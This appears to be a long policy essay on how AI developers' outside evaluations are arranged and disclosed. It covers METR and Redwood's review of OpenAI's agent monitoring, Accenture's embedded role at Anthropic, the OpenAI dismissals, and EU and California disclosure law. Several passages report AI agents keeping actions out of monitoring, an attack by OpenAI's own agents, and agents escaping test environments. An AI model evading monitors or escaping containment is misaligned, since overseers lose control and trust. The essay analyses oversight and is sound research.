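METR and Redwood Research carried out a second project at OpenAI the same summer, under terms that let them disclose less to the public. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had OpenAI employees with them on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

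METR found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Up to a quarter of that activity may therefore have gone unmonitored even when agents didn't use this method. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR hadn't verified this.

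OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time METR and Redwood Research had no right to disclose the cuts independently. Keeping the details of such weaknesses private is reasonable, but telling readers that something important is missing wouldn't help an attacker. METR and Redwood Research told readers about the restriction and said they expected more transparency next time.

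The same evaluators therefore had different rights to inform the public about work they did with the same developer in overlapping weeks. A reader who knows only that METR "evaluated OpenAI" can't tell which terms applied.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators much broader access than METR had in August. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says the evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

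With such access, an embedded evaluator could learn things that no pre-release test can show, for example that a team had skipped a check required by the company's safety policy, or that managers had overruled a warning. Anthropic says it wants the evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, but so far it has only promised all of this.

The reporting terms are less clear. Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators can report incidents and give the public a better-informed account of benefits and risks. It also says that no standards yet exist for what they should have access to or how they should report their findings, and that many details are still being worked out. This is candid, and fair given how new embedding is. However, AEF-1 already covers the reporting of outside assessments, and even without an industry standard, Anthropic could say whether Accenture may publish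 findings that Anthropic dislikes.

Editorial control matters more with embedded evaluators than with ordinary ones. An outsider who tests a model through a chat window learns little confidential information, so the developer has few legitimate reasons to cut the report. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. If the developer can remove any non-public information, as OpenAI could in August, more access means the developer may withhold a larger share of the evidence.

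Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It regards this as temporary and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, several times the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture therefore has a reason to do the job well, since its reputation will help it win those clients, but it may also hold back criticism to avoid alarming them.

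Accenture and Anthropic already did business together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a dedicated practice built around Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic (2025) called it a multi-year partnership to move businesses from trials of AI to full use. Accenture thus earns money by helping clients adopt the product it will now assess, and a report that found Claude unsafe could hurt that business. With so many staff working with Claude, Accenture is also close to being a customer, so the term "third party" slightly overstates its independence.

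Accenture may still evaluate Anthropic rigorously. It has a large reputation to protect, and its experience of how companies use AI could help it find problems that a research nonprofit would miss. But readers will need to know how much the wider partnership is worth, whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on it, and whether anyone from the business group can see or edit a report.

Anthropic also plans to use other evaluators. In September it was in talks with METR about trying parts of embedded evaluation at METR's expense. By 5 November METR had published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has reported its own incidents of agents escaping their test environments, but METR's list of publications up to that date included no investigation of them comparable to the one at OpenAI.

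The table compares what METR's report disclosed about its investigation with what was public about Accenture's work when Anthropic announced it.

| | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business |
| Time | Six days on site in three visits | Investment planned over five years |
| Methods | Analysis of messages and transcripts, much of it by AI models | Planned tests of models, alignment and safeguards |
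| Access | Over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Promised to be comparable to an employee's |
| Scope | Seven questions about a period that OpenAI chose | Details still being worked out |
| Editorial control | OpenAI could cut non-public information; METR could say whether important cuts remained unexplained | No settled terms for reporting |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free model use | Direct payment from Anthropic |
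| Other interests | Wants good relations with developers and future access | Existing business built around Claude |
| Not checked | OpenAI's own report, its fixes and most of the two months | Work had not yet begun |

METR's column lists more weaknesses partly because METR disclosed more. Accenture's arrangement doesn't deserve more trust just because it has fewer known faults.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

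On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The letter sets three minimum conditions, which the AFP report quotes. AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

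As far as outsiders can tell, Accenture meets the first condition. Direct payment from Anthropic doesn't break the third, which forbids only payment linked to the results. Whether Accenture meets the second depends on what "significant" business means. A joint business group and 30,000 trained staff look like significant business, unless the word means a large share of Accenture's total income. Under that definition, a very big company could do a great deal of work for a developer and still qualify. A workable rule would need to define "significant", perhaps as both a percentage of income and an absolute sum.

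A strict version of the condition would exclude most large consultancies and auditing firms, since many of them probably use or sell the leading AI models. These firms have the staff to expand quickly, which the small nonprofits lack. Specialist evaluators would benefit from keeping these competitors out, but the reason for the condition is sound, as Arthur Andersen's work for Enron showed.

METR would satisfy all three conditions more easily, but David Sacks and other critics question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have answered the letter publicly. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in general but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

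### The dismissals at OpenAI

An investigation like METR's depends on employees to answer questions and to find and explain records. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the attack.

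The former employees gave their accounts on social media and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Balesni wrote that, on his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. All three questioned whether the stated reasons were the real ones, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story published by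 KJZZ.

OpenAI says it dismissed them because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the employees' letter. They said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, encourages critical debate and forgives honest mistakes. They also agreed with the letter's call for continued work with outside safety organisations. They declined to discuss individual cases, which they said the company generally keeps private.

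Both sides indicate that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the matter. They disagree about whether anyone shared something they shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI would have acted the same way if the three had been less outspoken. An outsider can't settle either point without the messages, the policy and the findings of the internal investigation, none of which is public. METR declined to comment.

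OpenAI has reasons to be strict about confidential information. METR reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But employees who don't know which conversations are allowed are safest telling an evaluator as little as possible, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. The former employees warned that the dismissals were already having this effect on their colleagues.

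A written rule in the evaluation contract would help both sides. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss freely, name someone who can quickly approve anything else, and protect employees who follow it. The evaluator could then tell readers whether it had spoken to staff in private or with a manager present.

### OpenAI's agreements in November

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own embedded evaluations. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

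Apollo Research has disclosed the most about what it may publish. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports, which will include the questions the team couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood Research gave up the right to discuss cuts in their pilot. These terms also restrict the grounds for redaction more than the August terms did.

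Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, for example, Apollo could check the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken memories, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that was never recorded. After the dismissals, employees may be less willing to provide such evidence.

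The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its post that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Goodfire's reports should mention this, because a possible sale gives an evaluator's owners a far larger stake than any fee.

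In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls them a first phase and says they meet its commitments under the White House accord. It intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to additional models and to information about how test results affect its release decisions.

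## What does the law require to be disclosed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and their evaluators agreed their autumn 2026 terms in private contracts. Laws in the European Union and California now add some duties, but developers owe most of them to a regulator and few to the public. A regulator can demand more information or impose a fine, but a hospital choosing a chatbot or a journalist reading a system card on launch day can rely only on what the developer has to publish.

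### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

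The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

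The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

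The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher on short, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

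This makes sense for small updates, because there are few qualified evaluators and their time is better spent elsewhere. But the developer decides whether a model qualifies. If a model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to give outside researchers free access after release or publish a summary of the risk report. A mistaken decision would therefore remove several outside checks that could reveal the mistake. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, would still receive the developer's justification.

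The code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify how much money creates dependence. A fee worth 9% of an evaluator's income probably doesn't and one worth 60% probably does, but a developer could argue about anything in between. Very large firms can also meet the test more easily. Accenture doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, so its business built around Claude might not make it dependent, although the definition also calls for suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

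The code's access provisions come close to what evaluators have asked for. Evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and computing power, on the same terms as the developer's own testing teams. Where appropriate, this includes the model's full reasoning and internal activity, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluators' queries or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep test questions private.

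The words "adequate" and "appropriate" leave room for dispute, however. SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the period in the code's example. That alone wouldn't prove a breach, because the example applies to "most" risks and methods, and a developer might have given another evaluator longer.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. On outside evaluation, it has to include:

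- how each relevant test worked, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and all results that matter for understanding the risk
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the access and resources that the outside evaluators had
- why the developer chose those evaluators, or why it used none
- whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead
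- any available reports by the evaluators

The random samples are useful because the developer can't pick the most flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. Instead of describing the evaluators' access itself, the developer can arrange for them to report it directly to the AI Office. Their account would be more reliable, since an evaluator has little reason to hide that the developer refused a request.

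Developers can't redact the copy they send to the AI Office unless national security law requires it. But they have to include the evaluators' own reports only to the extent that doing so respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators keep control over publication. A contract might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, even though the developer would still have to report the results. For example, the AI Office could learn that an evaluator had four days and found nothing, without learning that the evaluator thought four days was too short.

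The full report can also arrive late. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it needn't include the full test results or the evaluators' reports, which could reach the AI Office three weeks after the launch.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to name the evaluators or state what access they had, who paid them or who approved the wording. A system card with one sentence about outside testing could probably satisfy this part of the code if the rest of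 the card covered the results and safeguards.

### Protection for researchers after release

The code requires more access for researchers who test a model once it is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning of both where it exists. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators, so applicants can at least see the grounds for a refusal.

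Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for reporting weaknesses. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

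This provides much of the legal and technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. It also sets the kind of deadline that OpenAI's published contract terms lack. But the deadline appears only in the measure on monitoring after release. For evaluators who test a model before release, the code mentions only that they should be able to keep control over publishing their findings, and it sets no time limit for a developer's review.

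The code also loosely covers a developer's own staff. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company that doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. It doesn't mention conversations with private evaluators, which were part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

The code itself contains no fines, but under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A signatory that ignored the code wouldn't automatically face a fine, but it would have to show that it had met the Act's requirements in another way.

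### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and test it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a page with the current text of the Act, the AI Office can do this to check whether a developer is following the law when the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. Outside experts can run the tests on the Commission's behalf. A request for access must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

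The Act mentions access through a programming interface, other technical means and source code, which left room for argument about whether it covers deeper access. The Commission published draft rules on 12 March 2026 to settle this. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), is dated 20 July and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

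Under these rules, the Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so the developer can't study the test as it happens. These powers match or exceed what Anthropic has promised Accenture. A developer that refuses the Commission's demands risks a fine.

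The rules don't set a minimum length for an evaluation or explicitly mention model versions without safeguards. The Commission could probably require both in its request, since it can ask for whatever access suits the purpose of the test.

The draft was weaker on conflicts of interest. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected that the draft didn't require the Commission's experts to declare their interests. Uuk works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He pointed out that the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who worked for the industry in the previous three years, while its food safety authority asks about interests from the previous five. Both agencies publish the declarations.

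The final rules require every appointed expert to declare their interests, and the Commission can end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to weigh these ties, so a recent contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone. That flexibility may be necessary while the field is small. Uuk suggested letting people come straight from industry until August 2028 and applying stricter limits afterwards.

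He also wanted to bar experts from working for a developer of such models for 12 months after their appointment. The final rules contain no such ban. They are stricter about the outside specialists whom a developer hires to read confidential documents in the European Commission's case file. The Commission must be told if one of these specialists takes a job with the developer or a company in the same market within three years of the investigation. No equivalent rule applies to the experts who tested the model, even though their judgement could decide the case.

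Neither the draft nor the final rules require the Commission to publish what it finds. Uuk proposed that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, with real trade secrets removed, because otherwise journalists and the European Parliament would struggle to judge how well it enforces the law. The final rules include detailed protections for business secrets. They let the Commission reject a developer's claim that something is confidential, or disclose it anyway if there is an overriding interest, but they give the public no right to see the results.

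### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the public a more direct right to information. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Since January 2026, they have also had to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

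That last item requires developers to disclose outside evaluation to the public, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it covers only the extent of the evaluators' involvement. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used no evaluators. If it did use them, it doesn't have to publish their contract, their fee or the requests it refused. A statement such as "Two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks before release" might well be enough.

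SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer's system card summarized a cautious report as "outside testers found no danger", the state's attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading. But to make that case, the attorney general would need to know what the original report said, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish it.

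The two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate the evaluators instead. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises "independent verification organisations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

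To be recognised by the state, an organisation must keep its operations and management independent of the company it assesses, and it must manage its conflicts of interest. The company may pay it at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor the amount depends on the results. This is close to SecureBio's policy. These rules would still allow the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

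Each recognised organisation must report every year to the agency and the state legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its recognition. The report summarises the organisation's standards and methods and describes any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The organisation can remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but any published version must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The organisation must also keep the full text for five years so that someone could check a suspicious cut later.

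These are good rules for redactions, but they apply to an annual report about the organisation as a whole. They don't help a reader who wants to know how it tested a particular model, or what the developer cut from the report on that model. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest, and removal is the main penalty.

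AB 1405 goes further on conflicts of interest but starts later. The agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors can sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". According to the digest in CalMatters, a registered auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't seek, discuss or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.

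The rule on jobs would cover the case that Bak-Coleman criticised, in which a METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic during an assessment. An earlier version of the bill instead banned auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, an auditor can apparently start talks the day after the audit ends. But the final law covers negotiations and business ties, which the digest of the earlier version doesn't mention. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would be a good test of the rule on business ties.

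The auditor's report goes to the audited company, with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The agency will publish information that auditors provide when they register, but the digest mentions no duty to publish the findings. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

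Many AI evaluations may fall outside AB 1405. SB 813 uses AB 1405's term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the term means the same in AB 1405, it would cover a check on whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but probably not SecureBio's test of whether a model can design dangerous DNA.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

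New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to developers of the most advanced models and relies heavily on the safety documents they publish. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but lets them use none. The public will gain less from the audits if only the developer and a regulator read the auditor's report, because customers will then know that an audit took place but not what it found.

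No federal law yet fills these gaps. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the White House accord's pledge on outside evaluators, so OpenAI's claim that its November agreements meet the accord has little legal significance. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress.

### How the laws cover the four matters

The table compares the European and Californian rules, which have the most detailed provisions on outside evaluation. "Regulator" includes California's legislature.

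| Rule | Methods and results | Access | Editorial control | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary, from August 2025) | Regulator: full description. Public: high-level summary, if needed | Regulator: what evaluators received. Public: no duty | Regulator: evaluators' reports, if confidentiality allows. Public: no duty, but a deadline protects publication by researchers after release | Regulator: why the developer chose the evaluator. Public: no duty |
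| Commission's own evaluations (from August 2026) | Public: no duty | The Commission sets its own access. Public: no duty | The Commission decides what to publish | Its experts must declare their interests |
| SB 53 (from January 2026) | Public: summary of assessments, results and evaluators' involvement | No specific duty | No specific duty, but a ban on misleading statements | No specific duty |
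| SB 813 (criteria due by January 2028) | Regulator: yearly summary of general methods | No duty | Organisations must explain cuts to their yearly report | Regulator: relevant changes in funding or governance |
| AB 1405 (registry by January 2029) | Audited company: the report | None in the digest | None in the digest | Bans on impairing ties and on job talks during an audit |

SB 53 is the only one of these rules that is already in force, binds developers and specifically requires them to tell the public about private evaluations. Developers must summarize the methods and results and disclose the evaluators' involvement. The EU's code also calls for a detailed account of access, but this goes only to the AI Office and comes only from developers that sign the code or choose to comply in the same way. The binding conflict-of-interest rules already in force apply to the Commission's own experts,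 not to the evaluators that developers hire.

The largest gap in these rules is editorial control. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to disclose that it had the right to approve an evaluator's report, or that it used that right to remove a finding. Suppose an evaluator gets four days with a model and has to cut one alarming result before publication. Under the EU's code, the AI Office should learn about the four days and the alarming result. Under SB 53, the public should learn that an evaluator was involved, but nobody would have to tell the public that a result was cut.

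## Should disclosure be mandatory?

California requires large developers to tell the public to what extent they used outside evaluators, but disclosing most of what readers need to know about access, payment and editing is still voluntary. A stricter law would be hard to justify if developers had good reasons to disclose this information anyway. In 1981, economists worked out the conditions under which sellers disclose voluntarily, and AI evaluation meets few of them.

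### Why a law might be unnecessary

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Customers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a sensible customer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". The seller knows customers will reason this way, so he reveals the exact number.

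The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose every developer has a safety score from an outside evaluator, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and at first only developers above 90 publish theirs. Readers should then estimate any unpublished score at 45, the average of the rest. Developers between 45 and 90 now gain by publishing, and once they do, the average unpublished score falls to 22.5. Developers above 22.5 then gain by publishing too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

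Paul Milgrom independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Hotz and Xiao summarise the two papers as showing that firms have strong incentives to reveal the quality of their products if they can do so verifiably and at negligible cost. Under those conditions, a law requiring disclosure would change nothing. Grossman's argument doesn't depend on competition or reputation, because it applies even to a monopolist who will never sell to the customer again.

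It does depend on several other conditions. One is that sellers can't get away with lying. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that this requires strong laws against fraud. Bans on misleading safety claims, such as California's, partly meet this condition.

The seller must also lose nothing by publishing. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the report helps its rivals. Developers with scores below a threshold T stay silent, and their average score is T/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 10 = T/2, and T is 20. A fifth of developers would therefore stay silent, and readers would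 be right to think that their results were poor.

Readers also have to notice when something has not been disclosed and assume the worst, and many don't. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed research on disclosure, mainly in health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. Someone who reads about a new model on launch day is unlikely to wonder which evaluators the developer left out.

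### When readers can't tell whether a test took place

Even perfectly rational readers can't interpret silence if they don't know whether the developer has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their company's future earnings. In the model that Smith's slides attribute to him, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no information.

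Take 1,000 developers whose models' true safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half of them have no test result to show, for reasons unrelated to safety. The other 500 know their score and can publish it or stay silent. A developer publishes if its score is higher than the value readers give to a silent developer, so the threshold T must equal the average score of everyone who is silent. If p is the share of developers without a result, then

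T = [50p + (1 − p)T²/200] / [p + (1 − p)T/100].

The numerator is the sum of silent developers' scores, and the denominator is their share of the total. With p = 0.5, this simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so the threshold T is about 41.4.

About 207 of the 500 developers with results therefore stay silent. Their average score is 20.7, but readers value them at 41.4 because they cannot tell them apart from the 500 untested developers, whose average is 50. Readers also undervalue the untested developers by 8.6 points on average. Given what readers can see, 41.4 is still the best estimate for any silent developer.

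When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, developers stay silent if they score below 100√p/(1 + √p), where p is the share of developers with no result. This threshold falls as readers become surer that a test took place. If one developer in ten has no result, those who score below 24 stay silent, and if one in a hundred has none, those below 9 do. A law that only required developers to reveal that a test had taken place could therefore bring out most of the hidden results, at least when readers know how to interpret silence. This is the strongest theoretical argument for the public registers of planned evaluations that Carro and colleagues proposed.

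The model is too pessimistic about bad news. Smith notes that managers often disclose it, and that researchers have struggled to fit this into such models. Managers may want a reputation for honesty or fear being sued for staying silent. AI developers have similar reasons to disclose. OpenAI invited METR to investigate an embarrassing attack by its own agents, although OpenAI's part in the attack was already public. A company can much more easily withhold a poor score from a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

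### What a mandate would add

This selective silence is the first argument for a mandate. A mandate would also make results easier to compare. Dranove and Jin list standardisation as a distinguishing feature of disclosure because it lets buyers compare sellers. Voluntary reports rarely allow this. If one developer states that its evaluator had 20 days and another doesn't mention time, a customer can't tell which clean result deserves more weight. NTIA considers disclosure of an audit's scope and methods especially important while audits still differ so much.

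People outside the industry also rely on safety claims that they can't check. A hospital can check a chatbot's speed and cost, but not whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Experience doesn't help much with rare disasters either, since a model can seem safe for years until the wrong person uses it. Polls suggest wide support for some kind of obligation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University survey in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if this slowed AI down. The question was about safety standards, though, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people think about disclosure.

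A legal duty would also strengthen an evaluator's position in negotiations. Suppose a developer asks an evaluator not to mention that it had only four days for the evaluation. Today the evaluator has to weigh honesty against the risk of not being invited back, and METR has admitted that its wish for good relations with developers affected its judgement calls. If the law required every report to state the number of days, the evaluator could reply that it had no choice. The developer couldn't find a more accommodating evaluator either, because the rule would bind them all. But the duty would cover only the facts listed in the law, and no law could stop an evaluator from softening its wording, for example by writing "notable" instead of "serious".

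Disclosure is also a fairly mild form of regulation. Unlike licensing, it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it doesn't ban products below a certain quality. An essay in The Regulatory Review notes that minimum standards can discourage new companies from entering a market and remove cheaper choices. The essay accepts that mandatory disclosure has pitfalls but argues that it would be premature to abandon it. Disclosure can also lead to tougher rules later. Dranove and Jin describe how the United States required disclosure of cars' rollover risk in 2000, then added minimum performance standards in 2005.

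### The objections

The most serious objection is that developers would commission fewer tests. In the example above, if a developer tests its model and may hide a bad score, readers value the model at 58.6 on average, because the developer publishes high scores and readers can't tell a hidden low score from a missing test. If a developer never tests, readers value its model at 41.4, so testing is worth about 17 points. If the law made every developer publish its score, readers would value a tested model at 50 on average. They would also value an untested model at 50, since a missing score would mean only that nobody had tested the model, so developers would no longer gain reputation on average by testing.

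Developers test for other reasons too, such as finding faults before criminals do, but a disclosure mandate might lead them to test less openly or less thoroughly. NTIA cites a warning from BSA, a trade group for software companies, that compulsory publication of internal assessments would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". An insurers' association made a similar point. Both comments are about companies' assessments of themselves, where candour matters most. If the mandate covered outside evaluations, a developer could also respond by inviting fewer evaluators or giving them less access.

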